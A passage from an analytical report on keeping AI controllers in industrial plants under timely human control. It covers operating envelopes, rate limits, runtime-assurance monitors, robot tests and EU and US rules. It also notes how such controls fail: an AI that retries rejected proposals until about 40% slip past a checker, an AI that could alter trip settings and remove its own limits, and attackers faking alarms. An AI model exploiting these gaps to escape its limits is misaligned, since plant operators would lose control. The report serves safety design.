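| Siemens controllers in the United States | Yes | None confirmed |
| Intrusions in the FBI's warnings | Yes | None reported |
| Israeli food producer | None reported | Destroyed compressors |
| US water and wastewater utilities | None publicly attributed | Lost pressure and flooding |
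| British gas-turbine plant | None publicly attributed | Four days offline |

None of these cases combines AI with physical damage, and physical attacks of any kind are still uncommon. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that the security company Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025. The number may be rising. Minnesota alone reported at least 30 water-related cyber incidents on 26 and 27 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked*, though some may not have had a physical effect.

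### Has anyone timed an attack to an approval process?

None of these cases shows an attacker deliberately timing an attack around an organisation's approvals. The closest evidence is Dragos's finding, reported by TechTarget, that several groups are mapping control loops and stealing configuration files and alarm data. Alarm records could help an attacker estimate how quickly operators respond, but Dragos describes the groups as learning how to disrupt processes, not how to act before managers can respond.

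Investigators would find such timing hard to prove, because an attack that succeeds while a manager is out of reach looks much the same whether the attacker planned it or got lucky. If approval takes 45 minutes, every attack that finishes sooner benefits from the delay, even if the attacker knows nothing about the company's procedures. The evidence therefore supports the claim that slow approval helps attackers whether or not they set out to exploit it, which is a weaker claim than Khan's.

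### Automatic isolation or human approval

ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Warns of AI-Enabled Cyberthreats* reports that in 2025, attackers took less than 30 minutes on average to spread beyond the first system they entered, while security teams took days to deal with an incident. Booz Allen therefore recommends that software isolate compromised systems and block malicious traffic automatically, within limits people have set beforehand.

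PacketViper, which sells such a defence, tested it in June 2026 against AI-assisted attack programs on power, water, fuel and building-climate networks. The company says in its announcement, *Full Stack AMTD Contains Autonomous AI-Augmented Red Team Agents* (2026), that the product blocked unauthorised commands in less than two milliseconds and took an average of 4 minutes 12 seconds to isolate the attacking programs across the whole network. At that speed, isolation would have finished almost 12 minutes before the end of Booz Allen's 16-minute attack and less than two minutes before the end of the six-minute one.

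The case for human approval is that software can mistake legitimate work for an attack. An engineer making an urgent change at night may send commands that have never been used at the plant. A person can phone the engineer to check before isolating the controller. Automatic isolation may interrupt the work, stop a healthy plant, or cut operators off from equipment they need to watch.

The evidence is weakest on how often this would happen. PacketViper reports no false alarms on legitimate traffic, but this is a seller's own result from four runs. Even if each run counts as a fair trial, the true chance of a false alarm per run could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Four staged attacks also provide little evidence about the months of ordinary maintenance, when most false alarms would occur. The disconnections in Virginia are a reason for caution, although that equipment was not reacting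 to attacks.

The choice between automatic isolation and human approval depends heavily on the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a plant suffers one real attack in 20 years, which would cost $10 million. Automatic isolation would stop the attack but would also shut the plant down for one false alarm a year. Requiring human approval would prevent the false shutdowns but come too late to stop the attack.

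| Cost of each unnecessary isolation | Total cost of false alarms over 20 years | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $4 million | Automatic isolation |
| $1 million | $20 million | Human approval |

A plant could sensibly automate some responses to an attack and leave others to a person. Cutting the link between the office network and the plant may cause little disruption if local controllers can keep the process running, so software could do it immediately. Disconnecting a controller from its operators, or shutting down the process, is far more disruptive and might need a person's approval. Automatic action is easier to justify if an attack could injure people, provided that the isolation itself leaves the process in a safe state.

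Automatic isolation also gives attackers a new target. An intruder could fake an attack convincingly enough to make the defence shut down the plant, which would be the same trick as feeding a controller false readings. A human check would stop some of these attempts, but the attacker could also trigger so many false alarms that real ones would have to wait for review.

Few industrial companies are far enough along with AI agents to face this choice. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey in which 5% of respondents had such agents in production for OT security and another 16.2% were running pilots. Nozomi sells OT security and co-sponsored the survey. Just over a third had controls to protect their AI tools from manipulation or similar attacks, but only 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them.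 Only 11.9% had formally reviewed which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation.

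## Approving actions in advance

Once a company has reviewed which AI decisions could affect its equipment, it can decide in advance which of them the AI may carry out alone. Relays and safety trips already work this way. But a learned controller can combine actions in ways nobody has listed, so engineers have to specify what it may adjust, how far, how fast and for how long, and what happens when it reaches a limit.

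### Operating envelopes

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose an operating envelope for AI that defends a power grid against intruders. It lists the actions the AI may take, such as isolating part of a network, and the equipment it must never alter without emergency authority, such as protection relays. It also sets a time after which an action lapses unless a person renews it, and a fallback for when sensors fail or the AI's confidence drops. They present no measurements, but the list of forbidden equipment has a clear purpose, since an AI that could change trip settings could remove the limits on its own behaviour.

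Under their rule, the AI must ask a person when an action has lasted too long, the AI's confidence is too low, or the risk or the effect on neighbouring operators is too high. Asking a person brings back the delay that the envelope was meant to avoid, so the system needs something safe to do while it waits. Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest a mode with fewer powers. The system could also reduce the request to a permitted size, for example by letting a robot grip an object with less force than it asked for.

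The right limits can change during the day. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* points out that stopping a machine may be harmless during a planned changeover but disastrous during a time-sensitive process. A single fixed limit would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. Limits that change with the state of production avoid this, but only if the system identifies that state correctly.

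### Rate limits, expiry and holding periods

A rate limit can lengthen the intervention window. In the hypothetical reactor example, an optimiser cuts the cooling flow, and the operator has 600 seconds to restore it. Suppose the reactor normally runs at 80% of full flow and is safe down to 60%. If the optimiser may lower the flow by only 2 percentage points a minute, the flow takes ten minutes to leave the safe range, so the window grows to at least 1,200 seconds. When the supervisor misses the first call, the latency is 690 seconds, and the rate limit raises the margin from −90 seconds to at least +510 seconds.

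A slow fall is easier to overlook than a sudden one, so the plant would also need an early alarm. An alarm at 75% would sound 150 seconds into the fall and still leave a margin of 360 seconds. The rate limit should apply only to reductions, because the operator may need to restore the flow quickly.

A limit on size would be simpler. Preventing the optimiser from ever going below 60% would rule out this failure, provided the engineers had the right figure. The rate limit helps if the figure is wrong.

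An expiry time works even if nobody is watching. Suppose each cut in cooling ends automatically after 300 seconds and the equipment needs another 120 seconds to restore full flow. The reactor is then back to normal after 420 seconds, with 180 to spare. The optimiser must not be able to renew the cut itself or repeat it immediately.

A holding period delays the start of an action so that people can cancel it. In the same plant, noticing, understanding and obtaining authority take 570 seconds if the supervisor misses the first call. Cancelling takes almost no time because no valve has moved yet, so a hold of about ten minutes would be enough. A delay that long does little harm when the aim is to save energy, but it is too long when the system must respond to a sudden fault. The plant also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Oktenli's proposal for weapons would abort the action, whereas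 a plant might let a minor change go ahead.

### Safety systems as automatic stops

A safety instrumented system responds to a measurement regardless of its cause, so it can protect an overheating vessel whether a stuck valve or an AI controller caused the problem. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites a 2024 ISO/IEC technical report on using such non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

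A plant should not rely on the trip as the AI's everyday limit. Suppose a trip fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If it is needed once in ten years, it will fail about once in 1,000 years. If an AI runs so close to the limit that the trip is needed ten times a year, the trip will fail about once in ten years. The operating envelope should therefore end well before the trip point, and engineers should record how often the AI sets off the trip.

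The safety system should also differ in design from the controller. *GURU* (2026) notes that the main worry about shared failures in nuclear digital control is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. A second copy of the same AI would therefore make a poor safety system.

### Runtime assurance: a simple controller takes over

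Stopping a process is needlessly disruptive when it could continue under a different controller. Runtime assurance makes that switch automatically. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as having three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be learned, normally runs the machine, a simpler controller can keep it safe, and a monitor selects which one to use.

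In each control cycle, the monitor predicts where the complex controller's next action would take the machine. If the simple controller could still recover from there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over until the machine is well inside its safe range.

The switch has to happen before the machine reaches the hazard. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no controller can save it. The distance it needs is

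stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

At 100 miles an hour and a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 125 metres. Every tenth of a second of delay in the monitor adds another 4.5 metres.

The method also works when the main controller is a person. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three orders to recover, but only the unconscious student could carry them out. Around the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

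The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is conventional automation. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13. According to Air Combat Command, it should activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground. Pilots would probably distrust a system that took over when they didn't need it.

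Aircraft are well suited to advance approval because levelling the wings and climbing is nearly always the right response to an imminent crash. A plant needs a backup controller that can recover it from a known range of conditions, and some processes, such as the ENEOS column, have no adequate backup.

### Tests on robots

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested runtime assurance on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path, introducing steering faults and varying how far ahead the monitor looked. Looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough in 4,000 simulated runs in which the robot behaved exactly as the monitor's model predicted, but it was not enough on the real robot. The table gives the largest distance from the path, in metres, on circular tracks.

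| Look-ahead | Backup controller A | Backup controller B | Switching between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

With the longest look-ahead, the backup controllers took control 70 times and the robot never left its corridor. That is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 4% per takeover, at 95% confidence. The monitor decided fast enough, taking 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. The difficulty was that the real robot behaved differently from the model. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a large difference invalidates safety guarantees derived from a model.

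In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied a broader set of limits on an AI agent controlling a simulated robot arm. A separate program checked each action the agent requested and then monitored it as it ran. About half of the 1,000 trials included an attempt at something forbidden, such as entering a closed zone. The checks blocked 96.2% of these attempts and rejected no permitted requests, although the researchers expect some false rejections in practice, where rules are less clear-cut.

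In other trials, a violation occurred after an approved action had begun. The monitor detected 61.3% of these violations, while methods that checked only beforehand detected none, so approved actions still need monitoring as they run. The monitor's detection rate was lowest, at 24.8%, when a person came too close, because it checked for people only in settings designated as shared with humans.

The 61.3% detection rate is a poor guide to performance on real robots. The researchers chose the monitor's chances of detecting a violation, which averaged 60%, so the result mostly reflects their choice. At the highest setting, the monitor detected 96.4% of violations, but a real monitor that sensitive would raise more false alarms.

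The study also reports that, in a simulation, software took less than 0.72 microseconds to check a request against a set of rules in 99% of cases. On a real robot, messages between programs would typically add 100 to 500 microseconds per call. The study simulated human approval with a random signal, so the figure doesn't include the time a person would need to notice a request, understand it and decide.

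Repeated requests can weaken such checks. Suppose each unsafe proposal has a 5% chance of passing, and the AI tries again after every rejection. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe proposal passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40% (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*). Engineers can limit the number of attempts, or have the checker work out the whole set of safe actions before it sees any proposal.

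### Choosing a form of control for three actions

The procedure below is a synthesis and has not had a trial in a plant. It builds on *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, whose criteria include how serious an error would be, whether people can reverse it, and whether they have time to review the action. That framework leaves physical systems for separate treatment, so the procedure adds two latency margins:

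approval margin = time the action can wait − governance latency

veto margin = time before a wrong action does lasting harm − governance latency

If the veto margin is comfortably positive, the system can act subject to a veto. If only the approval margin is comfortably positive, the system should wait for approval before acting. If both are negative, approving actions in advance is acceptable only when the company can tolerate the worst mistake possible within the limits. Otherwise, the system should not have the power to take the action.

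Take a plant whose governance latency is 690 seconds on a slow day. All the other figures are invented too.

| Action | Can wait | Approval margin | Lasting harm if wrong | Veto margin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the steam flow by up to 1% | Indefinitely | Positive | After 2 hours | +6,510 s | Veto |
| Release treated waste water into a river | 2 hours | +6,510 s | At once | −690 s | Prior approval |
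| Start emergency cooling | 20 seconds | −670 s | At once, but only a spoiled batch | −690 s | Advance approval |

The steam changes need a limit on their total as well as on the size of each one, because a 1% change every five minutes could add up to 24% in two hours. Emergency cooling may not need AI, since a conventional trip can start it just as fast.

If the waste-water tank were five minutes from overflowing, the approval margin would be −390 seconds, meaning approval would come 390 seconds too late. Because released water can't be recovered, the AI should not have the power to release it in this case, and the plant would need a larger tank or an earlier warning.

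*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) sets a stricter rule for business software, requiring every autonomous act to be authorised, audited and reversible. That rule would prohibit automatic emergency cooling in this plant, because nobody can recover a spoiled batch. For physical equipment, it makes more sense to ask whether the company can accept the worst result.

### Should a person approve every consequential action?

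The case for approval starts from Oktenli's objection that a machine too fast to stop acts without authority. An approver can also consider facts that no rule mentions, such as a maintenance crew near a valve. And when an action is irreversible, like releasing waste water, checking it afterwards is too late.

The opposing view is that approving each action at machine speed is only symbolic. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls it "theatre", and Yazdinejad and colleagues would move responsibility from the moment of action to the people who design the system and set its limits. Manufacturing Today adds that employees who have approved hundreds of accurate recommendations may stop examining them. Its article relies on software vendors, who benefit when customers automate more, but independent research supports the point. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*,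 found that experts as well as novices become complacent about reliable automation, and that training does little to prevent it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* hypothesizes that when there are many actions, carefully checking a sample would catch more errors than approving each one. This won't always hold. For example, if hurried approvers catch 10% of errors, while auditors check one action in ten and catch 80% of the errors in that sample, the auditors find only 8% of all errors. At that audit rate and accuracy, sampling catches more only if approvers catch less than 8%. Audits also find errors after the event, so they suit mistakes that people can reverse or that are likely to recur.

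Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI can manage the kind of variation found in its training data, but that crises in critical infrastructure often go beyond that range. They would leave millisecond balancing of a power grid to machines, require human approval for restoring service after a failure, and put people in command during a crisis. They also acknowledge that stress and too much information impair human judgement, so they don't assume that people can reliably rescue the system.

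Sorting actions by the time available resolves much of this disagreement. Nobody can usefully approve an action that has to happen within 20 seconds, but there is little reason to skip approval of one that can wait two hours. Sharma and Pursiainen are right that unfamiliar events need human judgement, but that judgement takes minutes. For fast disturbances, it is most useful for setting the limits beforehand and deciding afterwards when to restart.

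Someone still needs to answer for the result of an action approved in advance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that a named owner set each envelope and approve every change to it. This partly answers Oktenli's objection, because a person with authority has accepted the action, but that person did not know the circumstances in which it would happen.

### When the limits are wrong

The people who write the limits may not foresee the disturbance, as happened with Spain's automatic defences in April 2025. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime limits because no design work or testing can guarantee that a system will encounter only the behaviour its designers anticipated. But people also write runtime limits in advance, so those limits have the same weakness.

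The usual reply is a conservative default that restricts what the AI may do when conditions are unfamiliar. Jäger and colleagues' results support leaving a wide margin, because the longer look-ahead kept the robot safe despite errors in the model. But they learned how much margin the robot needed by letting it leave its path, and operators of a chemical plant cannot run that kind of test.

A default also works only if the system can tell that conditions are unfamiliar. Wan and colleagues proved a limit on this for cases where two situations produce identical sensor readings but an action is safe in one and dangerous in the other. A checker that permits the action 90% of the time in the safe situation must also permit it at least 90% of the time in the dangerous one. No rule can fix this without another source of information, such as a second sensor unaffected by an intruder or a fault.

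If Qin and colleagues' checking program fails, it blocks all actions, and they accept that this could cause harm when an action is urgent. An engineer should decide separately for each action whether such a failure blocks or allows it, because blocking a change in steam flow is harmless but blocking emergency cooling is not.

### When separately safe systems interact

Jäger and colleagues' robot also shows how two safe systems can fail together. With a look-ahead of half a second, each backup controller on its own kept the robot in its corridor in every test. When the robot could switch between them, it left the corridor three times in 43 takeovers. The data centres in Virginia had a similar problem on a far larger scale.

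The remedy is to test the systems together and limit their combined effect. In the robot's case, a longer look-ahead solved the problem, but engineers had to run the pair together to discover it. A large plant has too many combinations to test, so a cap on the combined effect is useful even when each agent has passed its own tests. For example, the plant could cap the total reduction in cooling that its AI agents may make in an hour.

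Using different designs reduces shared errors without removing them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports an experiment with 48 AI-written versions of one program. Taking the majority answer of three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. The improvement would probably have been larger if the three had failed independently, but many versions failed together where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

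### When limits loosen over time

As a system proves reliable, its owner has good reason to give it more freedom, as Google planned to do with its cooling system. Manufacturing Today recommends doing so one type of decision at a time, since good performance at sorting security alerts does not show that an AI can safely disconnect equipment. It also recommends tightening the limits automatically when data or conditions change. Otherwise, each extension can become the starting point for the next, as happened with Enbridge's ten-minute rule.

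An expiry date on the envelope means that someone has to justify the permission again to renew it. No study cited here measures whether this prevents limits from loosening, and renewal can become a formality. A company with 200 envelopes that expire annually would have to review almost four a week. Renewal would be a better check if the owner first had to review how often the AI had reached its limits, how often people had overridden it, and how long the last practice stop had taken.

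The evidence for drills is better. In Parasuraman and Manzey's review, people became more vigilant when the automation's reliability varied. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore recommends inserting occasional faults to see whether reviewers catch them, as well as timing practice halts. Plant staff would have to put these faults in a simulator or in recommendations that cannot reach the equipment. If a practice halt takes longer than the veto margin allows, the company should tighten the AI's limits until it can stop the AI faster.

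## What regulators and safety agencies require

The main rules and guidance on AI in industrial control don't require companies to measure how long a practice halt takes. Two sets of government guidance and two EU laws call for human control, but none sets a time within which a person must be able to step in. Some older rules for nuclear plants, pipelines and power grids do set such a time.

### The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

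*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the advice closest to the subject, and it is voluntary. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre (ACSC) and other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain.

The agencies advise infrastructure owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because of "latency limitations". They seem to mean the AI's own delay, since they warn elsewhere that AI may be too slow for the strict timing of industrial processes. Adding a person would increase that delay. The advice makes sense if conventional automation runs the fast control loops and the AI handles slower decisions, with a person approving its actions.

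The agencies come closer to addressing governance latency when they urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Operators can't use a veto if they notice too late, and requiring them to approve every action may delay urgent ones.

Their partial answer is to let certain events bring a person in. Where AI is changing the control logic, owners should add intervention points triggered by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the state of the process. The AI can then work alone in ordinary conditions. But the threshold has to be far enough from danger:

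distance from threshold to limit > rate of change × governance latency

The agencies don't explain how to choose a temperature threshold for calling a person in, so an owner could follow their advice and still have a negative margin. Akintoye and Harrow's compressor has an alarm at 80°C and a limit of 120°C. If it heats up by 4°C a minute and the governance latency is 690 seconds, a person called in at 80°C will be 90 seconds too late. The threshold would have to be below 74°C. At 8°C a minute it would have to be below 28°C, and a working compressor might be hotter than that all day.

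CISA and its partners say owners should be able to return any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide beforehand how poorly the AI must perform before they do so. Emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also warn of the loss of manual skills, and say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology.

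### The May 2026 guidance on AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint advice from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States). It mainly concerns agents built on language models. New Zealand's agency, NCSC-NZ, describes the setting as IT in its summary, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), but the agencies also address operators of critical infrastructure.

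The agencies are stricter about approval than the December guidance. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and no agent should carry out a high-impact action without prior human approval. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether to ask. The agencies' examples of actions that need approval are resetting systems, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. They recommend classifying actions by likelihood, possible impact and how easily people can reverse them.

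The agencies acknowledge that agents can outpace human monitoring, but they set no time limit for interrupting one. In uncertain situations, they want an agent to stop and refer the problem to a person, which is safe only if the process can safely go without action in the meantime. They also recommend ways to return to an earlier, trusted version of the software. This can undo a bad update but not physical effects, such as waste water already released into a river.

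An agent that had to start emergency cooling within 20 seconds could not wait for approval. Under this guidance, a company would not give an agent that job, because it isn't low-risk. The agencies therefore largely avoid the latency problem by keeping agents away from fast, dangerous actions. That is sensible while the technology is immature, but it offers less help to companies that have already gone further, such as Honeywell, whose agents for resolving abnormal conditions in a petrochemical plant would hardly count as low-risk.

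### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. Its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- monitor the system and detect anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it
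- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These abilities correspond to three parts of the latency sum: noticing a problem, understanding it and carrying out the stop. Article 26 covers the fourth by requiring the company using the system to give its overseers the necessary authority. The law therefore addresses every part of the delay but doesn't limit its length. Article 14 is more specific about some uses of biometric identification, for which it requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

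A lawyer could argue that the word "effectively" implies a time limit, since nobody can effectively oversee a system if every stop comes too late. Article 14 also requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy. The argument is plausible, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that the Commission's interpretation isn't binding.

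The reference to a safe state is useful, but a reactor that needs constant cooling can't reach one just by halting its controls. Its designers would have to provide a fallback.

### Which industrial systems the AI Act covers

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. In infrastructure, these are AI "safety components" used to manage and operate road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants and refineries are not on this list, although an AI safety component in certain regulated products can separately qualify as high-risk.

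The Commission's draft guidelines narrow the list further. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the organisation using the AI must also have official status as a "critical entity". The same program at a waterworks without that status would fall outside this category.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of where the boundary lies:

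| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a water supply | Yes |
| Anomaly detector that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Program that warns a grid control room of a likely outage | No |
| Forecast of grid imbalances, for example at 15-minute intervals | No |
| Program that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | No |

The anomaly detector and the outage warning are hard to tell apart, because both inform a person who then decides. The Commission also accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, but considers the link to harm too indirect.

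Controllers that act by themselves are harder to classify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, says that a system meant solely for optimisation or automation has no safety function. But the regulation's definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, another law firm's analysis, notes that this can cover systems nobody intended for safety.

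The European Union's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components as systems that infrastructure does not need in order to function. An AI that controls a waterworks' pumps to save energy might otherwise qualify as a safety component, but it doesn't fit this description if the waterworks can't run without it. A pressure sensor could therefore face stricter rules than the AI controlling the pumps, even though the AI could do more harm.

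### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed infrastructure uses, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of a model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one AI controller for a power grid in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones afterwards without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

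Industrial equipment can stay in use for decades, so some plants may run exempt controllers for a long time. Retraining a controller could end its exemption, but only if the retraining counts as a significant change in design.

### Autonomous machines under the Machinery Regulation

EU machinery rules cover equipment such as presses, industrial robots and self-driving site vehicles. A new regulation will replace the existing directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.

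The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires mobile machines that work without a driver to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information, stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position. The machine must alert the supervisor to present or impending dangerous situations that require intervention, and it must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

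The regulation also covers control systems that change their own behaviour. These systems must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, in effect its operating envelope. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. An emergency stop has to act as quickly as possible without creating further risks.

None of these requirements gives the supervisor a minimum amount of time to respond. Suppose a driverless truck travels at 5 metres a second and alerts its supervisor 20 metres before an obstacle. The supervisor has at most four seconds, and less after allowing for braking distance. The warning comes before the danger, but a supervisor watching several trucks could easily miss it, so the truck needs to brake by itself.

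The Digital Omnibus exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, to avoid two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Commission could specify how much warning a supervisor needs, a figure Article 14 does not give.

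### Rules that set a time and rules that don't

| Rule or guidance | Time for people to act | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on AI in OT, 2025 | None | |
| Guidance on AI agents, 2026 | None | |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None | |
| EU Machinery Regulation | None | |
| British nuclear guidance | A design may not rely on an operator for at least 30 minutes | Control room receives the indication |
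| US pipeline valve rule | At most 30 minutes to close the valves | Company identifies the rupture |
| NERC grid standard | At most 30 minutes to correct an imbalance | Imbalance exceeds the limit |

The nuclear figure is a minimum, so designers cannot rely on people for any action needed sooner and must install automatic systems. The other two are maximums, which require the company to make its people and equipment fast enough. Where no person could respond in time, as with data centres that disconnect from the grid, regulators set times for the equipment instead.

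Each of these rules deals with a narrow set of hazards, such as a broken pipeline or a reactor fault. The AI Act covers software for recruitment as well as for waterworks, so a single time limit in seconds could hardly suit every use. Technical standards for particular industries would be a better place for such limits.

### Writing, testing and enforcing a time requirement

A requirement could limit governance latency to a share of the intervention window instead of a fixed time. For example, a company that relies on a person to stop an AI system could have to show that the latency is no more than half the window. The fraction comes from the chemical industry's alarm guidelines and is somewhat arbitrary, but it leaves time for a slow crew or a missed call.

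The invented reactor, with a window of 600 seconds, would fail this test even if the operator could act alone, which takes 330 seconds. The rate limit on cooling cuts would raise the window to 1,200 seconds. The plant would then pass if the supervisor answered the first call, making the total response time 570 seconds, but fail if the supervisor missed it, making the total 690 seconds. The company would have to change who may order the stop, slow the AI further or add an automatic safeguard.

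Timed drills could partly test compliance. A plant would need 29 drills in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that staff succeed at least nine times in ten. At one drill a month, that would take almost two and a half years. Showing that they succeed at least 19 times in 20 would take 59 drills, or nearly five years. Drills can expose a plant that is much too slow, but they can't prove the very low failure rates that engineers expect of safety systems.

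An inspector could also measure the delay from logs. CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's decisions under the system's own identity, and their example of good monitoring includes timestamps. Starting the clock when the AI acted and stopping it when the process responded would avoid the pipeline rule's late start.

The intervention window would be harder to check. The company would calculate it, and an optimistic estimate could make a slow plant look compliant. Inspectors would need to review the calculation as carefully as the drill results.

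Responsibility for the delay is also divided between the equipment supplier and the company that runs the plant. The supplier can guarantee how fast its stop function works, but not how quickly the plant's supervisor answers the phone. In the reactor example, carrying out the stop takes only 120 of the 690 seconds. Product laws such as the Machinery Regulation are therefore suited to limiting the equipment's share of the delay, while the rest needs rules for the company that runs the plant.

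### The case against fixed limits

The simplest objection is that processes differ too much for a single time limit. A limit of 30 minutes would be useless for the refinery's steam pipe, which reaches its design limit in about five minutes, and could be needlessly strict for a tank that takes a day to fill.

A deadline may also make decisions worse. Operators in a hurry make more mistakes, and some would stop a process that is running normally just to be safe, which can be dangerous. Others might approve requests without reading them. The deadline could also reduce human control if a company that can't meet it replaces the human supervisor with a second AI. The nuclear rule also moves early decisions from people to machines, but those machines are conventional safety systems that engineers can test thoroughly.

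Written rules can also fail, as Enbridge's ten-minute limit did. The NRC dropped its proposed time criterion for nuclear operators because it considered the criterion unnecessary.

These are good reasons not to impose one number on every plant, but they are weaker objections to measuring the delay and comparing it with the window. The reactor overheats after 600 seconds with or without a rule, so the time pressure already exists. The amount of work is a more serious problem, because a plant may have hundreds of automated actions and would have to estimate a window for each. A regulator could limit the duty to cases where an action might injure people or cause major damage and the company relies on a person to prevent the harm.

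A fixed minimum could still serve as a default for companies that have no measurements, even if it is as rough as Britain's 30-minute nuclear rule. For AI controllers, any figure chosen now would be a guess. The published accounts of the ENEOS and Aramco plants don't include how long a takeover lasts. If companies had to report those times, regulators could base a limit on them.
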